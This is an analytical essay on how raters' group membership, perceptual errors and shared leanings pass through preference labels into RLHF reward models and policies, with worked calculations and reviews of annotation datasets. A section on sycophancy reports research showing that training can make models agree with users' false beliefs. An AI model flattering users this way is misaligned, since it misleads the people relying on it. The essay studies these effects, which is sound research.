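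A rater who understands the sentence might still mark it as offensive. Such English may sound ruder to them, they may dislike the people they associate with it, or they may believe that a chatbot should never talk like that. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that American raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. A general readiness to flag would have raised both ratings, so attitudes towards Black people are a better explanation. Misreading could still have contributed, because the study measured raters' beliefs but not their understanding. Showing raters a paraphrase could test this. Those who then withdrew the label had probably misread the sentence, while those who kept it had some other reason.

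In the third case, a chatbot's story praises a Black lawyer for being articulate. Four raters see a compliment. The fifth, who is Black, has often heard such praise from people who seemed surprised, and flags it as a stereotype. This rater may have higher sensitivity and have noticed something the others can't see. The rater may also need less evidence to flag something, want to protect their own group, or think that such praise does harm even when everyone recognises where it comes from.

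Real labels often don't rule out any of these possibilities. In *STAR* (2024), a project in which people tried to provoke language models into breaking rules, annotators judged dialogues about hate speech and stereotypes. Annotators who belonged to the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for other annotators. When the two topics were analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only for hate speech.

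Even if every one of those dialogues did break the rule, so that 45% and 30% are hit rates, the 15-point gap is equally compatible with a difference in sensitivity and with a difference in criterion alone. If both groups would also have flagged 10% of harmless dialogues, the in-group annotators were more sensitive, with a $d'$ of 1.16 against 0.76. If the in-group annotators would instead have flagged 19% of harmless dialogues and the others 10%, the two groups had practically the same sensitivity (0.75 and 0.76) and differed only in criterion.

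### What a crossed design can isolate

To isolate a perceptual advantage, a study of raters needs the same balanced (crossed) design as the emotion studies. Matsumoto (2002) describes this design, which has four cells, in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*. Here each letter stands for the raters' average sensitivity.

| Content | Raters from group A | Raters from group B |
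|---|---|---|
| From group A | W | X |
| From group B | Y | Z |

The own-group advantage is the interaction, $(W - X) - (Y - Z)$, which cancels out any general difference in the raters' skill or in the difficulty of the content. Matsumoto's stricter test requires each group to outperform the other on its own group's content (W above X, and Z above Y). The results for the posed clips in the Chinese–Dutch emotion study showed a positive interaction but did not meet this test. Matsumoto counted only 21 studies with a crossed design among the 97 in Elfenbein and Ambady's meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002).

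An own-group advantage can occur together with differences in how difficult the content is. *The other-race effect and holistic processing across racial groups* tested four groups of viewers on Chinese, Caucasian and African faces. Overall, they did best with Caucasian faces and worst with Chinese ones, but each group also had an own-race advantage. *Differences in Looking at Own- and Other-Race Faces Are Subtle and Analysis-Dependent* tested only Caucasian viewers, so their lower scores for Chinese faces could reflect either an own-race advantage or the difficulty of those faces.

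Matsumoto also requires content from both groups to be equivalent in everything except the group. To get 56 emotional expressions with matching muscle movements from Japanese and Caucasian people, he and the psychologist Paul Ekman took about 5,000 photographs. This matching is sensible for testing whether a face's race alone affects how people read it, but it is less useful for studying raters, because if two groups show anger differently, raters have to cope with that difference.

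Even a crossed design needs a right answer that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. Suppose each group finds its own jokes harmless and the other group's jokes offensive. The ratings would show a strong interaction across the four cells, but favouritism or a different sense of humour could cause it just as well as perceptual error. With a right answer, the researcher can score accuracy rather than just agreement. Each group's content must also include both rude and harmless messages. Otherwise, a rater who excuses everything from their own group could get a perfect score on its harmless messages.

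A difference between rater groups alone is therefore weak evidence of its cause. Matsumoto (2017) makes this point about differences between cultures in general in *Methodological Issues Regarding Cross-Cultural Studies of Judgments of Facial Expressions*. Even the full design can show only that a perceptual advantage exists, not where it came from. In *Overlap in processing advantages for minimal ingroups and the self*, participants were more sensitive to shapes that stood for their own group than to those for another, although the groups were arbitrary and nobody had a lifetime's experience of them.

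Some rating tasks have known right answers, as when researchers alter one of two accurate portraits by a known amount or ask what an AAL sentence means. There is no known right answer for how harmful a stereotype is. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) treats the true severity of a harmful output as not directly observable. To measure how well a rater's scores follow severity, it offers two substitutes for the true value, either the verdicts of trained raters who apply written guidelines or the ratings of the crowd without the people under evaluation. Neither is neutral between groups, because guidelines reflect the views of whoever wrote them and a crowd drawn mostly from one group will tend to reflect that group's perception. A rater who does poorly on this measure may be missing differences in severity, or may be noticing harms that the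 guidelines or the crowd overlook.

### When a group difference is an error

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement between annotators into noise and signal. Noise comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and other mistakes, which developers should find and fix. Signal comes from the beliefs and experiences that some tasks require annotators to draw on, and developers should keep it. An own-group perceptual error is hard to place in this division. It is a mistake, but members of the same group make it repeatedly, so in a table of labels by group it would look just like a shared belief.

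What counts as a mistake also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, a kind of "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

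Whether the flag on the articulate lawyer is right depends on the annotator's role. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the flag is right only if the designers would have flagged the story too. OpenAI took this approach for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Coyne reports that agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against a prospective annotator. A person who often noticed stereotypes that the researchers missed would have looked like a poor annotator.

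If the raters are giving evidence about whether the story does harm, the one who flagged it may be right and the other four wrong. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, to support the claim that often only the people affected by a decision can foresee how it will harm them. In that case, a majority vote would discard the best evidence. The usual defence of majorities, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters' errors are independent. Four raters who all lack the relevant experience may not meet either condition.

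If the annotators instead give evidence about what the community finds offensive, no sincere answer is wrong. The useful result is the proportion, one in five, and the possible error is in the sample, which may have too few or too many people from one group. Coyne recommends this role for questions of offensiveness. The consequence for the AAL label is uncomfortable, because if prejudice against AAL speakers is widespread in the community, an accurate measurement will include it. Favouritism is an error in evidence about facts, but here it becomes part of what the developer set out to measure.

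When the raters' judgments are treated as authoritative, the flag loses by four votes to one, assuming that the raters are a representative sample and the majority decides. The rater who flagged the story was outvoted but not mistaken. Coyne notes that designers might still give minority groups extra weight for fairness.

Misperception is harder to excuse in any of the roles. A developer who wants the better likeness wants raters who can see which one it is. Coyne treats this as a case where the designers themselves prefer to track an objective standard. But designers who misperceive the same things as the raters could put the same mistakes into the answers they use to check the raters, and agreement would then hide the problem. The authority to decide doesn't justify a misreading either. A representative panel may legitimately decide that a chatbot should avoid blunt sentences, but a member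 who mistook "Don't nobody never say nothing to them" for an order was voting on a meaning the sentence didn't have.

Developers often leave raters' role unclear. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to evaluate whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whether raters should apply company policy, their own judgment or the community's standards. If one group tends to apply company policy and another its own judgment, their labels will differ even if both groups perceive the outputs equally well and hold the same values.

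## What fitting a reward model does to each kind of error

A label has the same effect on a reward model whether it results from perceptual error, favouritism or considered judgment. The effect of errors depends on the pattern they form across many labels. If raters often confuse the better output with the worse one, the reward model learns a smaller difference between them. If raters tend to choose the same one of two equally good outputs, it learns a difference in quality that doesn't exist. We can calculate both effects with the Bradley–Terry formula, and so test the third premise, that errors remain when developers pool labels from many raters.

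### When raters often pick the worse output

Suppose each pair of outputs shows one person, from either group A or group B, and one output is better. Raters pick the better one 90% of the time when the person belongs to their own group and 75% of the time otherwise. These figures are invented, but the drop is similar to one in the British photo-matching study, where White participants scored 16 points lower on Asian faces than on White faces.

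The calculation needs some further assumptions. All pairs are equally hard, raters make their mistakes independently, and there are plenty of labels. The reward model can tell content about A from content about B, and its fitted probabilities match the raters' choices exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that an ideal fit has this last property if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters pick the better output with probability $p$, the fitted margin is then

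$$r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives 2.20 (ln 9) for 90% accuracy and 1.10 (ln 3) for 75%. With raters from group A only, the reward model ranks the outputs correctly for both groups, but the signal is half as strong for B. The table compares this with other ways of collecting labels.

| Raters | Correct labels on A's content | Margin | Correct labels on B's content | Margin |
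|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 90% | 2.20 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 80% from A, 20% from B | 87% | 1.90 | 78% | 1.27 |
| Half from each group | 82.5% | 1.55 | 82.5% | 1.55 |
| All from A, majority of five | 99.1% | 4.75 | 89.6% | 2.16 |

Mixing the raters narrows the gap, partly by making the labels on A's content worse. The balanced pool closes the gap completely only because, in this example, both groups have an equal advantage with their own members. The face studies suggest that real advantages are often unequal.

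In the last row, five raters from group A judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice. The accuracy gap shrinks from 15 points to 9.5, but the gap in margins grows from 1.10 to 2.59, because the logarithm of the odds rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. A developer who checks only label accuracy would see an improvement, even though the reward model already separated A's outputs from each other more sharply than B's and that difference has grown.

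Zhang and colleagues found that majority votes also produce larger margins in practice. They trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and tested them on pairs where no annotator had opposed the majority. The model trained on majority votes gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every individual label. The difference was much smaller with a second dataset (0.75 compared with 0.72).

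The same experiments cast doubt on the assumption of an exact fit. The reward models were about as decisive on pairs that annotators disagreed about as on pairs they agreed about. If real reward models are this insensitive to disagreement, B's margin may not shrink as much as the formula predicts. However, most of the disagreements in those datasets involved things like length, level of detail or an ambiguous prompt, where individuals differ from one pair to the next. A reward model should more easily pick up a drop in accuracy that always comes with the same kind of content.

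Majority voting also helps less if some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose raters from A get half of B's pairs right 95% of the time and the other half only 55% of the time. Their average is still 75%, but a majority of five is right on only 79.6% of B's pairs, compared with 89.6% if all the pairs were equally hard. Voting gets the easy pairs right almost every time but barely improves accuracy on the hard ones. Uneven difficulty is probably closer to what happens with real faces, since participants in the British study agreed to some extent on which pairs were difficult.

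A weaker margin can let the worse output score higher when likeness competes with something else. In the portrait example from the first section, the worse likeness had the nicer light. Suppose nicer light adds 1.5 to a portrait's score whoever is in it, and the accuracies above apply to portraits with equal light. With raters from A only, the better likeness of a person from A still wins by 0.70, but the better likeness of a person from B loses by 0.40. Raters would choose the better likeness of the person from B only 40% of the time, and a majority of five would choose it about 32% of the time, so voting makes this error worse. The error doesn't require any rater to prefer bad portraits of people from B, because it arises from raters seeing the light more clearly than the face.

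Small margins can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy improves very slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly. The paper derives a minimum training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores for one prompt spread around their average. For two equally likely outputs, the variance is a quarter of the squared margin, so it falls from 1.21 for A's content to 0.30 for B's. Other things being equal, the minimum training time would be about 1.6 times as long for a training set about B as for one about A. This ratio compares lower bounds, so the actual training times could differ by more or less. The bound uses the average variance over all the training prompts, so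 it can't be used to calculate a separate time for B's share of a mixed set. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward model sometimes improved a policy more than the true reward did, because its scores were further apart.

### When raters share a leaning

Now suppose two replies are equally good, but only one is in AAL, and raters choose the other one 55% of the time. The fitted margin is only 0.20. Taking the majority vote of five raters raises the 55% to 59.3% and the margin to 0.38. With 101 raters, the majority would choose the reply that isn't in AAL about 84% of the time. Extra votes mostly helped raters find the better output in the earlier example, but when the replies are equally good, they make the raters' slight preference look like a consensus.

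Training a policy can strengthen the leaning much more. If training reaches the best possible solution to the objective given in the first section, the policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\tau$ is the penalty weight and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two outputs, training multiplies the odds of producing the first rather than the second by $e^{\Delta r/\tau}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward margin between them. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce either reply. At a penalty weight of 1, the trained policy produces the favoured one 55% of the time, just as often as the raters chose it. At a weight of 0.1, the margin counts ten times over, the odds become 7.4 to 1, and the policy produces the favoured reply 88% of the time. If the developer had also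 used majority votes of five, the figure would be 98%.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They show that the trained policy is guaranteed to match the raters' preferences only if the penalty weight is 1 and the starting model favours no output over another. At a weight of 0.1, a 70% preference among raters becomes a preference of more than 99% in the policy. With no penalty, a policy that maximises its score will always give the answer that 51% of raters prefer.

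A weight of 0.1 isn't unusually low. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested five weights in an online version of direct preference optimisation, from 0.1, the strongest penalty, down to 0.002. Weaker penalties generally led to higher "gold" ratings, the paper's stand-in for true quality, so developers have a reason to use them. At a weight of 0.02, the ideal policy would turn the 55% leaning into a near certainty.

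Real policies may move less than this. Developers often stop training before it reaches the ideal solution, and if they rescale the scores, a weight of 0.1 has a different effect. The starting model also rarely gives two outputs equal probability. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from a starting model, one response often had nearly all the probability. If the higher-scoring reply starts with a 1% chance against the other, multiplying its odds by 7.4 raises that chance only to 7%.

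The penalty weight also changes which errors matter most. At 0.1, B's margin of 1.10 becomes odds of about 59,000 to 1, so when two portraits differ only in likeness, the ideal policy almost always produces the better one. Here training makes up for the raters' lower accuracy, but it also magnifies a leaning that looked much milder. If the worse likeness has the nicer light, though, the policy produces the better likeness 99.9% of the time for A and about 2% for B. Low accuracy is therefore most dangerous when it lets some other quality decide the ranking.

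### Sycophancy and stressed raters

Two analyses from 2026 follow biased labels through the same stages, though neither concerns in-group perception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases any property of the outputs exactly when that property correlates positively with $e^{r/\tau}$ among the starting model's outputs. When the penalty is strong, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

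Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. The difference depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement in those comparisons, so a preference for agreement in most of them isn't enough. If raters favour agreement 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but reject it 95% of the time in a tenth kind, the average is negative and agreeing answers score lower overall. These results assume unlimited data and an ideal fit. Another theorem allows for an imperfect fit if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the fitting error.

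One experiment tested whether public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Each question had 64 generated answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others, as the direction of the score difference predicted. The experiment did not vary the raters, so it can't show that their preferences caused the score differences.

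The theorem about policy training holds for any property, so "agrees with the user" can be replaced with "is not in AAL" or "shows a White face". The requirement for mixed comparisons also applies, so labels on two portraits of the same woman can't teach the reward model to score her group lower. The 30–40% figure does not apply, because it concerns flattery rather than how often reward models favour one group.

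Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under stress, for example after hours of reading about abuse, come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress changes the probability of choosing such a response by $\delta$, the pooled probability changes by $f\delta$. In their example, stressed raters provide 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, which moves an even choice to 53% and creates a reward margin of 0.12. At a penalty weight of 0.1, an ideal policy that started out indifferent would choose the validating response 77% of the time. These values are illustrative, and the paper presents no measurements of stressed raters.

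Their formula also works for a leaning that only some raters have. The imagined rater in the previous section, who misheard an unfamiliar dialect, judged the message in that dialect to be the ruder of two harmless ones 64% of the time. If one rater in ten does this and the rest have no leaning, the pooled figure is 51.4%. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy would still avoid the dialect 63% of the time, again assuming it started out equally likely to use the dialect or not. The other nine raters dilute the error but don't cancel it, because none of them leans the opposite way.

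Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a shift in raters' average judgment survives pooling even if every rater works independently. Correlation between raters' errors makes the average less precise. In one of their examples, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, and provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The 3-point shift stays the same, but the standard error of an evenly split vote rises from 1.6 to 7.2 points, so an auditor with one label from each rater would probably miss the shift. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among the raters who train language models.

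Stress comes and goes, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session or after distressing material. But a rater's group doesn't change during a session, so a leaning that depends on it may not cause such drift.

### Why more data does not remove a leaning

In a large preference dataset, independent labeling errors largely average out, but a bias that raters share does not. Suppose raters with no leaning compare equally good outputs. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points, so chance alone can easily produce a 55% majority. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to half a point, and the vote will almost certainly be close to even. If the raters instead lean 55% one way, 10,000 labels make the leaning unmistakable, and the reward model learns it more reliably than it would from 100.

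*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training chatbots for a product already in use, shows how well training can tolerate noisy labels. Three annotators reviewed each item, and the developers trained some reward models on all the labels, including contradictory ones. These models scored 59–62% when tested against one randomly chosen label per item, but 71–72% on items where all three annotators had agreed. The developers treated this agreement as a stable ground truth, but while it is a good check for random mistakes, it doesn't detect a shared leaning, because annotators who share one will also agree.

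Keeping only unanimous labels could increase the imbalance between groups. In the worked example, three raters from group A would agree on 73% of the pairs about A but only 44% of the pairs about B. About 0.1% of the unanimous labels would be wrong for A's content and 3.6% for B's. The remaining labels would be more accurate for both groups, but far fewer of them would be about B.

With independent noise, averaging makes the ranking more certain but doesn't restore the strength of the signal. A million labels from raters who are right 75% of the time still give a margin of 1.10, because their mistakes shrink the margin just as a smaller difference in quality would.

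Simulations support this. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a model to predict human ratings from the scores of several AI judges, then corrupted some of the ratings. With random noise in 30% of them, the model still explained more than half of the variation. Ratings that were consistently high or low, or squeezed into a narrow part of the scale, did more damage. With half the ratings corrupted in these ways, the model explained less than 40% of the variation. The two figures come from different amounts of corruption, so they don't show exactly how much worse the systematic errors were. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that averaging across a panel of AI judges reduces errors peculiar to one judge but can't correct an error they all make.

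Shared leanings of this size do occur in real preference data. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why trained language models give repetitive answers, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, meaning the one whose wording a base model gave a higher probability. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied a response's odds of being preferred by 1.42 to 1.47, depending on the base model. Such a response would win about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the example.

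Some of that preference may be reasonable, since typical wording is often easier to read, even when two responses are equally correct. But it could put AAL at a disadvantage if base models give AAL a lower probability than other English. *Verbalized Sampling* did not test dialects. Any such preference could come from what raters are used to reading, without any hostility towards people who write in AAL.

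## Whether labels differ with the rater's group

Raters' in-group bias can reach a reward model only if it is in their labels. Raters from different groups do label the same outputs differently, most visibly when they judge harm, but these gaps are much smaller than the differences between individuals. A gap alone also doesn't establish the second premise, that rating tasks draw on people's perception of their own and other groups. Testing that premise requires questions with a right answer, which judgments of harm lack, and a record of the target group (the group an item depicts or concerns), which many datasets don't include.

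### Who the raters are

Companies publish little about the people whose judgments train their models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that developers control who gives feedback but often don't document that choice. As a possible explanation for their results, they suggest that labelling work has become concentrated in a few regions where many people speak English and wages are low.

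Academic datasets come with more detail about their raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) object that earlier preference datasets often used small or narrow samples and gave little information about individual raters. For PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, they recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. One sample roughly matches the British census and another the US census. For other countries, they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, which kept the countries with the most active Prolific workforces from dominating. The pool still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

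In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) compared a demographically varied pool of raters with professional raters trained in safety policy. They had no demographic information about the professionals, so they couldn't tell whether the two pools disagreed because of training or background.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, warn that a dataset's annotators may resemble the population overall, while only people from majority groups label many of the items. Suppose one rater in ten belongs to a certain group and a developer assigns raters at random. With three raters per item, 73% of items will have no rater from that group, and with five, 59% will. If members of the group perceive something that others miss, most items will have no label that reflects it.

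### Judgments of harm

Research on raters' groups began with studies of how people label toxic social media posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that American crowdworkers were less likely to call a tweet in African American Language (AAL) offensive when they knew its dialect. The experiment varied what raters knew about the dialect but not which group the raters belonged to, so it couldn't test for an own-group advantage.

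*Annotators with Attitudes*, the later study that linked racist beliefs to harsher ratings of AAL, came closer. It recorded raters' characteristics and whether each post was in AAL or attacked Black people. But its clearest results concerned raters' beliefs. Maurer and colleagues list it among the studies that found no demographic differences, while Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, cite it among those that did.

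DICES (2023), a dataset by Aroyo and colleagues, contains dozens of safety ratings for each of its chatbot conversations, so researchers can compare how different groups of raters judge the same conversation. This comparison can show that one group finds more conversations unsafe, but to detect an own-group advantage, researchers must also sort the conversations by the group they concern.

Rastogi and colleagues extended this work to generated images in a dataset called DIVE. They recruited people in the United States and Britain from 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each saw about 50 of 1,000 images, along with the prompts that had produced them, and scored each image from 0 to 4, first for how harmful they found it and then for how harmful they thought other people would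 find it. Raters from between 20 and 30 of the groups scored each image.

Participants in a public challenge had submitted all the images as unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues prioritized those on which the submitter and five trained raters had disagreed. Rater groups may therefore differ more on these images than on ordinary outputs.

When raters judged harm to themselves, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55. When raters judged harm to others, these probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52. White raters seem to have known that other people would object to some images that didn't bother them. This fits a difference in experience or values better than a failure to see what was in the picture, since raters who missed the offensive detail would have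 had trouble predicting that anyone would object to it.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the small pools that developers often use. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and called the image unsafe if a set's average passed a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two pools reached opposite verdicts in at least half the repetitions. Of the 450 images in the "Bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other raters passed, while White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. A developer who recruited all five raters from one group would reach a different verdict on roughly one bias image in twenty.

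These extra flags could reflect higher sensitivity or only a lower criterion for flagging. The three groups with the extra flags also gave the highest average scores for harm to others (middle column of the table). South Asian raters flagged extra images in the explicit and violent categories too, and Black raters did so in the violent category. A general readiness to flag would also explain these results.

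| Raters | Average harm to the rater (0–4) | Average harm to others (0–4) | Match with trained raters on bias (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.28 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.30 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.29 |

The last column comes from Mishra and colleagues, who reanalysed the DIVE ratings to see whether a group gave higher scores to more severe images. Their measure has two parts. The first rises when each step up the scale brings a larger share of images that the reference raters call unsafe. If that share is 30% both among the images a group scored 2 and among those it scored 3, the developer can't learn anything about severity from whether the group gave an image a 2 or a 3. The second part rises when a group scores unsafe images higher than safe ones.

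Across all images, Latinx and East Asian groups' scores separated the images that trained raters considered unsafe from the safe ones about as well as other groups' scores did, but fine steps on their scale matched the trained raters' view of severity least closely. When the benchmark was the rest of the crowd instead, Black groups did worst on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, and that the trained raters' guidelines may cover those groups' concerns better.

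The results also varied with the type of harm. Latinx raters had the weakest match with the trained raters on sexual images but the strongest on bias, a pattern that a general weakness in perceiving severity wouldn't produce. South Asian raters flagged more bias images than other groups, yet had the weakest match on bias. They may have noticed harms the guidelines overlook, but the measure of match also falls when a group doesn't use the whole scale.

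The severity analysis groups images by type of harm, not by the people in them, so it can't detect an own-group advantage. A second dataset in the same paper, with 107,620 social media comments, has a similar limit. In that dataset, raters aged 18 to 24 followed the crowd's view of severity most closely, while raters who considered religion important followed it less closely. The earlier researchers who collected the comments noted that they came from sites where young people were most active. The younger raters may have perceived severity better because they were familiar with the slang, but this is a guess.

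### Preferences between chatbot answers

Preference labelling is a different task from safety rating. In PRISM, participants filled in a survey about themselves and the qualities they wanted in a chatbot. They then wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four language models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Kirk and colleagues asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects as well as ordinary requests, because they wanted topics on which people disagree.

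The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, preferences were spread fairly evenly across the top ten models.

Groups also differed in what they asked about. Americans asked about abortion more often than people elsewhere, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Since some models did well on controversial subjects and badly on ordinary requests, a group could favour a model because of what its members asked. But Kirk and colleagues found that topic doesn't fully explain the differences in preference, because people who gave near-identical prompts still preferred different answers. In one cluster of such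 prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. These results show disagreement between individuals, but not necessarily between groups.

In another test, Kirk and colleagues had samples of participants choose one model for everyone. The choices of 100 White Americans seemed to suit the whole population better than those of a representative sample of the same size, but they left non-White participants worse off, which a population-wide average would not have shown. Even the most popular model was the first choice in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared, so no sample of raters would have chosen a model that most people preferred.

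Li and colleagues tested the PRISM survey answers for group differences before comparing the ratings with existing reward models' scores. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants' scores and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. Answers varied somewhat with every characteristic they examined, most of all with religion, location and ethnicity. Groups differed most on how much they cared about values, creativity, safety and diversity. Black participants, for example, gave more weight than others to creativity, diversity and personalisation.

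These are differences in what people want rather than in what they perceive, since the survey questions did not involve looking at an output. Stated wishes are also an unreliable guide to labels. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Li and colleagues also found group differences in those later reasons, but in a large sample even a small difference can be statistically significant.

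PRISM can't reveal an own-group advantage. Participants rated answers to their own prompts, so raters from different groups rarely judged the same item, and the dataset has no right answers for measuring their accuracy. Participants also read text, which has none of the facial or vocal cues that produced the advantage in the laboratory.

### How much a rater's group predicts

If group membership strongly shaped people's labels, knowing a rater's group should make the labels easier to predict. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues gave a neural network a separate layer for each subgroup of annotators, such as each age band. They compared it with a network without annotator information and with one that used randomly shuffled groups. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), the network with real groups did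 no better than either. But the 2026 paper found that demographics contributed substantially when it combined several characteristics instead of using one at a time.

Other later studies find that the item matters far more than the rater. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels for sexism in tweets and attributed 92% of the variance to differences between the tweets. Demographics and unexplained error accounted for the remaining 8%. Women's and men's labels did not differ significantly, although women, as the usual targets of sexism, might be expected to notice more of it.

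The same analysis found that annotators from Africa had only 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. If the comparison group would call a tweet sexist half the time, annotators from Africa would do so about 6% of the time. A group can therefore differ sharply from others even when demographics explain little of the overall variance, particularly if most annotators belong to other groups.

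Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured this more directly in three datasets with several annotators per item. They treat a label as the sum of three parts:

$$y = c + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is how the whole population would judge the item, $\delta$ is the shift associated with the annotator's demographics, and $\varepsilon$ is everything specific to the individual. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same item. In DICES, which has about 81 labels per item, the maximum was 1.7%. Pairs of annotators agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and sharing a group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points.

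These numbers look negligible, but both measures square the difference between groups. Suppose a share $p_1$ of one group and $p_2$ of another would flag an item. On average, two raters from the same group then agree more often than two raters from different groups by

$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

In the *STAR* dialogues, annotators from the targeted group flagged 45% of the dialogues and other annotators flagged 30%. On a single item with those rates, two raters from the same group would agree about 54% of the time, compared with 52% for raters from different groups, a difference of 2.25 points. A 3.1-point difference in agreement corresponds to a gap in flagging rates of about 18 points. Such gaps also explain little of the variance in ratings. If two groups of equal size rate an item that splits opinion evenly, a 13-point gap explains 1.7% of the variance.

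A reward model can learn from much smaller gaps than that. In the earlier calculation, a 55% preference for replies that weren't in AAL was enough to shift a trained policy heavily, and a 5-point gap between groups would raise same-group agreement by only a quarter of a point. Low predictive power is therefore weak evidence that groups label alike, though it is better evidence that demographics are a poor guide to how a particular person will label something.

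However, the 18 points may combine gaps in different directions on different items. For example, one group might flag more jokes about religion and fewer about politics. A reward model learns a leaning only if the gap has the same direction across some kind of content that the model can detect. The agreement figures and shares of variance don't show whether that happens.

Wang and colleagues found that language models predicted individual labels hardly any better when given the annotator's demographics. The balanced accuracy of the models they prompted rose from 58.7% to about 59%. Predictions of a group's average judgment improved more clearly, because averaging over many raters reduces individual variation but not differences between groups. Predictions for the whole population improved most, but part of that gain had little to do with groups. Without demographic information, the models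 tended to overestimate how much people agreed, and describing a particular annotator in the prompt reduced that error.

Maurer and colleagues tested four datasets with a stricter method that gave each rater and each item its own baseline, so that one harsh rater who labelled many posts would not be mistaken for a group difference. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. One of these was POPQUORN, whose creators had reported demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues think the separate baselines may explain why their result differs. Their method also shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss a real but modest effect.

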